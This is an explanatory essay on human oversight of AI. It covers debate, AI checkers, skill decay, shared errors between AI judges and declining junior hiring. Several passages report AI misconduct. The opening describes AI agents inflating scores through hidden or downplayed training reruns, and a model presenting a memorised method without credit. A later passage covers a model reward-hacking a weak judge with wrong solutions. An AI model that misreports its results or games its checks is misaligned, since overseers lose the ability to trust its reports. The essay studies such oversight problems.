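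The models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good results. Training results vary by chance, so this makes even a useless method look better. If chance alone moves scores by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

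To find the problems in the write-ups, Epoch's researchers had to know that identical runs vary, recognise older methods described in new terms, and notice that Sol's technique made training much slower. Sol's gain looked more than twice as large before they adjusted for the slowdown. They also needed the models' records, because even an expert could not have discovered Sol's reruns from the write-up alone.

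People still need this kind of judgement when they use newer models. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised, and did not mention where the idea came from. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

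Experts caught serious faults in these studies, but no novices graded the same work, so we can't tell how many of those faults a novice would have missed. A comparison would have to include different kinds of faults. Anyone can see that a paper exceeds its page limit, as both of the agents' papers did, and a careful outsider might question a sweeping conclusion drawn from a few failures. But recognising an old method under a new name requires having read the older papers.

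Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies in which expert users relied on AI too much, especially on work slightly outside their own field. One example is a developer who has an AI agent write code in a programming language she doesn't know. Her years of experience may lead her to trust her judgement, but much of what she knows concerns other languages.

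### Correcting the fault and its cause

Rejecting a bad answer does not fix the system that produced it. If the hospital's AI starts to miss bleeding in the brain on scans from a newly installed scanner, people have to notice the fault, find its cause and change the system so that the fault does not recur.

| Step | What people do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | A radiologist sees bleeding that the AI did not mark and overrides it | What bleeding looks like on a scan |
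| Find the cause | Staff compare the missed cases and discover that all came from the new scanner | How the scanners differ, and what images developers used to train the AI |
| Change the system | Engineers retrain the AI on images from the new scanner and retest it on the old ones | How to change the AI without damaging what already works |

Without the engineers, the radiologist could protect the hospital's patients only one at a time, and only for as long as she kept noticing errors. The engineers might never learn that anything was wrong if she didn't tell them. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate overseeing single outputs in real time from the slower work of monitoring results over many cases and retraining or redesigning the system.

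Even specialists can find a fault and fail to correct it. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues noticed that their agents settled on an approach too quickly. They told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring before they wrote anything, though a second AI could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The rule made little difference. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The remedy was sensible, but the researchers had not found the cause of the fault, and they still disagree about whether it was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or something else.

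When AI reviewers told the agents that their evidence was weak, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of collecting better evidence. These changes made the papers more honest but did not improve the research.

In software, one person often has to do all the correcting. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise AI coding agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code, by configuring it and working out a plan with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result.

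A developer who knows why the last change broke the payment system can add a standing rule to the agent's configuration to stop the fault from recurring. If she knows only that something broke, she can ask the agent to try again and may well get working code, but she won't know what rule to add.

The developers found agent-written code hard to review and looked for shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, add that developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The developers also became "cognitively distant" from the code, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

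A test can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. If a program fails only when two tasks finish in an unusual order, it will pass every test in which they finish in the usual order. A developer could add the missing test only if she already suspects that the order matters, so she can't rely on tests to replace that knowledge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as efficient rather than perfect oversight, and taking them may be reasonable when a bug would do little harm. The interviews don't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users and expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

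Other experienced developers have similar worries. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising coding agents, includes a survey of 21 users, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

### Can overseers manage with higher-level knowledge?

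Early programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Today a program called a compiler produces those instructions from a more readable language, and few programmers could follow the result. Yet programmers gained control of their software, in a sense, because they could build larger programs and think about what those programs should do. Perhaps AI is the next step, as some of Anthropic's engineers believe, and overseers will need to understand aims and designs but not code.

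The history shows that people can control a system without understanding every layer of it, and the Riemann hypothesis is an even better example. But a compiler, unlike an AI system, translates a language with an exact meaning and is designed to preserve that meaning. When a program misbehaves, the fault is nearly always in the code that the programmer wrote and can read.

A request in English leaves many decisions open. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to delete inactive customer accounts. Does an account with no purchases for two years but an unpaid refund count as inactive? The agent has to decide, and its decision appears in the code it writes. The manager can see why the refund matters without knowing how to program, but she needs some way to discover that the agent made a choice, such as reading the code, asking the right question, or testing the code on such an account.

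Programmers can also ignore machine code because specialists maintain the compilers and repair them when they fail. Lean users depend on specialists in the same way, since they trust a small program called the kernel to check every proof. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found a spate of them in the kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes spending part of a summer's leave writing a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its reliability. It was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis. Thousands of mathematicians can now rely on the checker without knowing how it works, because Breitner and a few others understand it.

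The objection therefore shows that fewer people need low-level knowledge, perhaps very few in some fields, but some still do. It is strongest where the lower layer is exact and rarely fails. It also assumes that people can acquire the higher-level knowledge without the lower. Programmers can learn a modern language without first learning machine code, but it is much less clear whether someone can learn to judge the design of a large program without ever having written and repaired one. If Shen and Tamkin are right that engineers learn to find faults by fixing their own, the two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate.

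### When AI judges better than the experts

In some fields the overseer may simply be worse at the job than the AI. Bainbridge raised this problem in 1983, and TasteVal gives it a number. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models and human experts direct the same coding agent in experiments on AI research problems. They compared them by how much computing time each needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours

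If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies, and used the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Multipliers have been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

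Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify the submissions, and it found no truly new invention among the experts' submissions or the 540 it examined from the models, so a lack of originality alone does not explain why the experts lost. On problems like these, an overseer who overruled Opus 5.5's choice of experiment because she preferred another would often slow the research.

The result covers choosing and interpreting experiments once somebody has set the problem, but not deciding which problems are worth solving. The tasks were also deliberately easy to verify, usually with a reliable score in under ten minutes, whereas much important research has no such quick, reliable score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

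The human experts kept one advantage that matters directly for oversight. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, one of the other leading models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to measure it. Epoch's researchers used the same knowledge of run-to-run variation to expose the inflated results. A model can therefore be more efficient than experts overall but worse at judging whether a result is real.

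Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should defer by default to an AI that is usually right. He makes exceptions for when a question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, when the AI shows bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when people know something that the AI probably did not take into account. He rejects the view that people should put aside their own reasons altogether, which rests on the argument that mixing a worse judgement with a better one lowers accuracy.

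Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, and the AI will be right in about 69% of those disagreements. If the expert always overrules the AI, accuracy falls to 80%, and if she never does, it stays at 90%. If she could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed, accuracy would rise to 98%.

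No expert could do that perfectly, and the possible gain shrinks if the expert and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. But the calculation shows how someone less accurate than an AI can still improve its results. She needs to know where her own knowledge is better than the AI's, and to accept the AI's answers elsewhere. Lange's conditions all require something similar. To recognise that a question lies outside the AI's proven field, a doctor must know which patients its developers tested it on and see how her own patient differs. She needs less medical knowledge for this than she would to make every diagnosis herself, but she still needs some.

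## Can AI checking replace human expertise?

A doctor who usually defers to a diagnostic AI still has to recognise the patients it may misdiagnose. Perhaps a second AI system could do most of that for her. It could compare her patient with the patients developers used to test the first system, and point out two blood results that don't fit the diagnosis. She would then need to know only enough to judge those results.

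AI checking might reduce the need for human expertise because people can often judge an answer, or a specific criticism of it, that they could not have produced. An AI critic can read every line of a long program without tiring and flag parts for a reviewer to check. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person may not have to find them. With a proof checker, people have even less to do, because they need to vet only the statement being proved, such as the Riemann hypothesis. If such methods keep improving, a few people with moderate knowledge might supervise work that now takes many experts.

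### Non-experts with AI help

Researchers call this approach scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they cannot judge alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to test it. Researchers choose a task that an AI system does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then work with the AI, and experts only grade the result.

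In a simplified trial with exam questions from many fields, people alone got 57% right, the AI alone got at most 66%, and people who could question the AI in a chat got 75%. Experts would probably have got about 90%. Some participants asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

The trial had results from only four people on each task. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers would not, yet they were still too confident. On the 84 exam questions where the group had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them.

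More recent experiments have used AI that is at least as good as its human judges. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online workers to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were true. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people only those sentences, and leaving the rest to the AI, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the web evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

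The effect of AI help depended on what workers saw and how much practice they had. Workers who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, after more practice, workers from the same pool were individually right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. The evidence then no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced it. Help that works for beginners may be useless or harmful to more skilled people.

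*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of oversight tasks, such as spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. In the study, 416 online workers judged nearly 4,000 items from tests that are hard for AI models. Unaided panels of three workers were right on 62.5% of items, and the AI was right on 65.3%. Because they made different mistakes, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%.

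No method in the study came close to that. Rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer did no better, on average, than always using the better of the two. Seeing the AI's suggestions also seems to have made workers worse at catching its errors. On items that the AI got wrong, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when workers chose from three answers that the AI suggested. When the AI instead broke the task into parts, accuracy on such items fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy rose on items that the AI got right, so overall accuracy changed by only a point or two. An employer who tracked overall accuracy would not notice that staff had stopped correcting many of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

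The evidence on debate is more encouraging but not strong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known developments in science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, made no clear difference. However, the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, and by a rough calculation its final score is not clearly better than guessing or than the single-adviser group's score. Groups that read debates and then voted, with more weight for confident members, did better, at 65.3%.

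AI might also take over the judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people assessed claims about COVID-19 with 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In a study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though this may be due to chance.

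In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model instead of human judges to decide whether each solution was right. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, up from 72.6% without it, which closed about 45% of the gap to the accuracy it reached when trained on the correct answers.

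The critic needed a word limit because without one it won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge found convincing. Kenton and colleagues could tell whether the judge was reliable because they knew the answers to the problems. In a field without known answers, someone would need another way to check the judge's reliability.

More capable AI may also be harder to supervise with these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several kinds of oversight, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a stronger AI adviser and became less accurate as a result.

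AI help can therefore make non-experts better judges, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether it makes up for missing expertise. The recent ones did not give experts the same tasks with the same help, so nobody knows how far the non-experts were behind experts.

### Adding up human skill and AI checking

Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting an AI system's errors from taking over when it fails. A good AI checker helps detect errors, but it may leave people less able to take over. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this trade-off.

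A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so a measure of detection has to include false alarms. The standard measure is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5% of good work therefore has a d′ of 1.645. Someone who flags work at random has a d′ of zero.

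If several sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up when d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people without special training would notice, such as a program that won't start. Skill is what trained people add, and the last term is what the AI checker adds. The formula uses squares because combining evidence works like averaging measurements. The average of four independent measurements is only twice as precise as one measurement, so four times as much evidence doubles d′.

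Suppose the baseline contributes 0.25 to d′², skill contributes 2.46 and the checker 6.25. Then d′² is 8.96 and d′ is about 2.99. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the organisation catches 91.1% of errors. If the checker stops working, d′² falls to 2.71 and the organisation catches 50% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

The formula also shows why a better checker reduces the day-to-day value of skill. The table gives the share of errors caught as skill rises from 2 to 3, again at a 5% false-alarm rate.

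| Checker's contribution | Skill of 2 | Skill of 3 | Gain from the extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 56.3% | About 12 points |
| 2.25 | 68.3% | 75.8% | About 7.5 points |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | About 0.1 points |

An extra unit of human skill adds almost nothing when the best AI checker is working, and helps a lot only when that checker is unavailable.

Keeping people skilled costs money, because they need training and because doing work by hand for practice is slower than using AI. In the model, an organisation decides each period how much practice and training to pay for. People lose 15% of their skill per period, and the checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time, for about eight periods at a time on average. Gan and Gan compared three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are.

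| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught after ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When its checker fails, its people catch barely more than the 13% or so of errors that people with no training in the task would catch. It starts rebuilding expertise at once, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the organisation with the weakest checker.

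All these percentages come from the model. Gan and Gan chose its inputs to illustrate how it works, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. The model also doesn't fix the length of a period, which is however long people take to lose 15% of their skill, so ten periods of catching too few errors could last ten months or ten years. The 21.5% figure is the worst case, when an interruption follows a long spell of normal working. Averaged over many simulated interruptions, the organisation catches about 28% of errors at the start.

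### Why a careful organisation lets its skill go

Unlike the companies in Hendrycks's story, the organisations in this model have no rivals and are not complacent. They know that skills fade and checkers fail, and they bear the full cost of every error they miss. They keep less skill because this minimises their total cost.

Organisations with better checkers also miss fewer errors overall. In a long simulation, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest missed 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker missed 41.3%, and the one with the weakest missed 23.0%. An online shop that uses AI to check its price lists should probably buy the best checker and accept that it will miss more errors during interruptions.

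A hospital might instead aim to guarantee a minimum level of detection whenever the checker fails, even if it fails only once in ten years. Minimizing expected cost gives little weight to a rare failure, however badly the staff would cope with it. With a guaranteed minimum, nobody has to estimate how often rare failures will happen.

Suppose an organisation must always be able to catch at least half of all errors without its checker. In the model, this requirement adds no cost with the weakest and middle checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the organisation's costs by about 15%.

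The guarantee costs little compared with what the checker saves. An organisation starting from the same level of skill has costs per period of 1.203 with the middle checker and 0.701 with the best one, in the model's units. The guarantee raises the lower figure to 0.807, so an organisation that bought the best checker and paid to keep its people skilled would still have costs about a third lower than with the middle checker. A stricter guarantee would cost more. Catching 90% of errors without the checker takes a skill of 8.31, 17 times what the organisation with the best checker keeps. The required reserve would also be larger if training took several periods to have an effect.

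Few real organisations pay for all the harm they cause. If the organisation with the middle checker paid for only 30% of it, it would keep a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and would catch 23% of errors when the checker failed instead of 50%. As in the model of knowledge collapse, the people who decide how much to learn would ignore losses that fall on others. Making organisations liable for those losses would help, but even a fully liable organisation with the best checker would not meet the guarantee unless required to.

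### When the organisation needs less human skill, or more

The argument assumes that skill and checking are substitutes. But some tools make expertise more valuable. For example, better AI proof-writing makes people who can vet a statement more useful, and an AI reviewer's long list of faults is more useful to a researcher who can tell which ones are fatal. Gan and Gan suggest testing people of different skill with and without the checker. If it adds more to the d′² of skilled people than to that of less skilled people, the organisation may have good reason to keep the skilled people.

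Their formula also allows a checker to make skill more valuable when an organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3%. Weak evidence then seldom justifies an alarm, and skill and the checker may each be too weak to justify one alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first unit of skill adds about 8 points to detection without a checker and 9.5 points with a weak one that contributes 1.75. This effect disappears once the checker and the baseline together catch half of all errors, so it matters little for good checkers.

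In many places, people can manage an interruption in AI checking without much skill of their own. A software company can delay a release until its code scanner works again, though a hospital can't delay treating a patient with bleeding in the brain. An organisation can also accept more false alarms for a while. If the organisation with the best checker let its staff flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption rather than 21.5%.

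A backup checker may be the simplest remedy. If the organisation with the best checker kept the weakest one as a backup, it would catch about 53% of errors when the main checker failed, as long as it did not cut its training further. That would meet the guarantee with almost no human skill.

These remedies work only if somebody notices that the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but if the work changes and the checker no longer detects the errors in it, the checker will keep approving the work. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers, including deliberately planted errors. This would reveal many silent failures, though people can only plant the kinds of errors they have thought of.

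The model also leaves out automation bias. It assumes that people make full use of their own evidence as well as the checker's, but the workers in the study by Shi and colleagues seem to have relied less on their own judgement when they saw the AI's. If skilled reviewers do the same, they will catch fewer errors than the table shows, even while the checker is working.

### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

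Adding up the evidence makes sense only if the sources make mistakes independently. Suppose the organisation with the middle checker buys a second, equally good one. If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, d′² rises from 8.96 to 15.21, and the organisation catches 98.8% of errors. If they always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and the organisation still catches 91.1%. If it wrongly assumed the mistakes were unrelated, it would expect to miss about 1% of errors but would miss about 9%.

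The same problem arises when the checker shares blind spots with the AI system whose work it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two AI models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, the overlap is 5%. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent errors.

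One precaution is to pair models from different families, such as using a model from Meta to check one from Alibaba. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a mixed pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, hardly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Mixing families reduces only the correlation between errors, while many of the shared errors come from how often each model is wrong.

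Larger panels don't help much either. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges Kohli added, it would never be worth more than about 2.6.

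All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected less than once. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, and the panel did no better than its best member. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the errors may be differences of interpretation.

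Researchers have found shared errors in other tasks too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge and between judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Because these models also make fewer errors, the number of shared errors may still fall, but the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that another AI model would also make.

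AI models' mistakes overlap less with people's than with each other's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, errors had a correlation of 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between a model and a panel of people. By Kohli's formula, the two models count as 1.25 independent votes, and the model and the panel count as 1.42, which is a real but not large advantage. The people were not experts, and it is unclear whether experts' errors would overlap with AI's more or less than theirs did.

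Shared errors therefore weaken the argument that a good checker makes human skill redundant. If the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks, a person with different ones is worth more than the formula implies, even on an ordinary day. An organisation that knew this would keep more skilled people than one that overrated its checkers because it took agreement between its AI systems as proof of accuracy.

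Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and looked like correct ones. Anyone who can count will notice such an error about sixty-one and seventy-two, but only someone who knows a rarely used drug will notice one about its dose.

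## Is the supply of people able to oversee AI shrinking?

A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose of a rarely used drug probably learned to do so as a junior, preparing routine orders beside someone more experienced. If software prepares those orders, the pharmacy has less reason to hire juniors. It loses little this year, because the experienced pharmacist is still there. But when she retires, fewer people will have the training to replace her. Other employers will also have fewer trained pharmacists to hire, because some of the juniors she would have trained would have gone to work for them.

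Employers have always had this reason to leave training to others. But a junior used to repay some of the cost by doing simple work, and AI can now do much of that work for less.

### How AI changes whom beginners learn from

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model to study how automation affects tacit knowledge, the part of expertise that people cannot fully write down. A junior investment banker can fill in a financial model by following instructions. But choosing the right model and noticing an anomaly that the standard checks miss take judgement, which juniors learn by working with people who have it.

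Everyone in the model is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, so the expert hires N − I novices for the rest. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. There are too few novices for every expert, so only the most skilled experts, a share of 1/(N − I), hire any.

In Ide's illustration, N is 2.7 and I is 1, so ten experts with projects employ 17 novices. The top 59% of experts have projects. Then machines become able to do more of the tasks, raising I to 1.5, and ten experts need only 12 novices. Every novice still finds a job because less skilled experts can now hire, and the top 83% of experts have projects. But the share of novices who learn from the best tenth of experts falls from 17% to 12%.

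Output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per period, where θ, set to 0.5 here, measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. The new automation cuts growth from about 30% per period to about 10%. At first, output is 68% higher than it would have been without the automation, because machines do the tasks better and more experts are working. That lead is gone by the third period after the change, and output then falls further and further behind.

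The experts automate anyway, because each gets the extra output at once, while the loss falls later on people who would have learned from the novices she did not hire. In principle, a novice could pay an expert enough to make up for the lost output, since learning from a top expert will raise the novice's income for the rest of her career. But novices have little money, and banks will not lend against know-how they cannot inspect or repossess. A novice can offer only her labour, perhaps by working long hours for low pay, and automation makes that labour less valuable.

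The result could reverse if AI saved experts enough supervision time. An expert who needs only 1.2 novices per project but can now run two projects takes on 2.4 novices. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing also does no harm. New technology can create junior work too. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced manual arithmetic but left complicated formulas that someone had to audit.

Ide judges that AI has so far displaced juniors more than it has let experts take on extra projects. But the studies behind this view count young people's jobs and do not record who they work with. Reports that graduates are joining smaller firms, which once struggled to attract them, are anecdotal. The evidence that a beginner's surroundings matter is stronger. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later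 wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research.

### When work gets cheaper and checking does not

Ide's novices all find work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens if the work that trains them disappears. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task.) Their model compares two costs. The cost to automate a task is

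c_A = H / [K × (A + R)]

where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and R is a company's private knowledge, such as its records of unusual cases. The cost to verify the result is

c_V = w × t / S

where w is the checker's pay, t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. The delay is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company. Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate but does nothing to the cost of a human check.

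Firms will automate a task once AI can do it for less than a person's wage. They will check the result only if checking costs less than they are willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. This zone grows as AI improves, because more tasks become cheap to automate, and as people lose experience, because checking becomes more expensive.

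They call the loss of experience the "missing junior loop", and describe it with an equation for the stock of human experience:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (M + σV)^(1−γ) − d × S

E is time spent studying, M is time on routine work and V is time on simulated practice. The fidelity σ runs from 0, for a useless simulation, to 1, for one as instructive as real work. A low γ means people learn a job mostly by doing it. δ sets how fast experience builds up, and d sets how fast it wears away. Study and practice are multiplied together, so someone who never practises gains no experience however much she studies.

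Suppose beginners study for one day a week and do routine work for four. Let γ be 0.25 and let experience wear away at 10% a year. If AI then takes over three of the four working days, the stock of experience depends on what beginners do with the time:

| Use of the three days | Experience after ten years | Experience in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither study nor practice | 59% of the old level | 35% |
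| Study | 68% | 50% |
| Simulated practice, half as instructive as real work | 81% | 70% |

In the first case, checking a task costs about 1.7 times as much after ten years if pay stays the same. A firm willing to pay up to 1.5 times today's cost would have stopped checking by then. These inputs are invented to show how the equation works, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate them for any real profession.

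In the equation, time spent checking AI's work adds nothing to experience, yet the senior patent lawyers in the Google trial became better reviewers while working with AI. If three days of reviewing taught beginners half as much as three days of doing the work, the stock would settle at 70%, as it does with the simulation. The trial could not show whether juniors learn that much from reviewing. The formula for checking time, by contrast, understates the effect of inexperience. It assumes that a checker with half the experience takes twice as long but still finds the fault, when a real beginner might never find it.

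Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse" that affects people who are already experts. Suppose a lawyer corrects contracts drafted by an AI system. Her firm trains the next version on her corrections, so it makes fewer of those mistakes and the firm needs her less. If she refused the work, another lawyer would probably take it. In the paper's economic model, each hour that experts spend on such work adds a fixed amount to company knowledge, which makes more tasks cheap to automate.

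The curse threatens the lawyer's income more than it threatens oversight. If the system has really learned what she knows, people have less need to look for the errors she has already corrected. Oversight still depends on people who can find the errors nobody has corrected yet, and firms that have stopped training juniors will have fewer of these people.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

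Both models concern the long run, but their starting point should already be visible in employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the top two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest.

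The number of young people in the exposed jobs has fallen by 11%, which leaves it 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Several details fit the worry about training. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap for young people comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more of them leaving their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human work. Where people mostly use AI to support their work, employment is flat or rising. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that employment of young people has fallen in jobs that rely on written-down knowledge, while employment of experienced people has grown in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Employers may therefore be paying for experience while offering fewer chances to acquire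 it. But the decline and the growth may be in different occupations, and a firm that hires fewer customer service agents is not necessarily training fewer engineers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that jobs require, and part of it predates ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records, which over-represent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

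Ide cites other studies with mixed results. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, while senior employment held steady. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots spread widely and changed how people worked but had little measurable effect on earnings.

The French evidence is weaker than the American. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer contracts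 were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Firms have fewer posts to fill when fewer people leave, so a drop in hiring alone does not show how many fewer young people are doing the work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, the French Treasury, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It also notes that some firms use AI as an excuse for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

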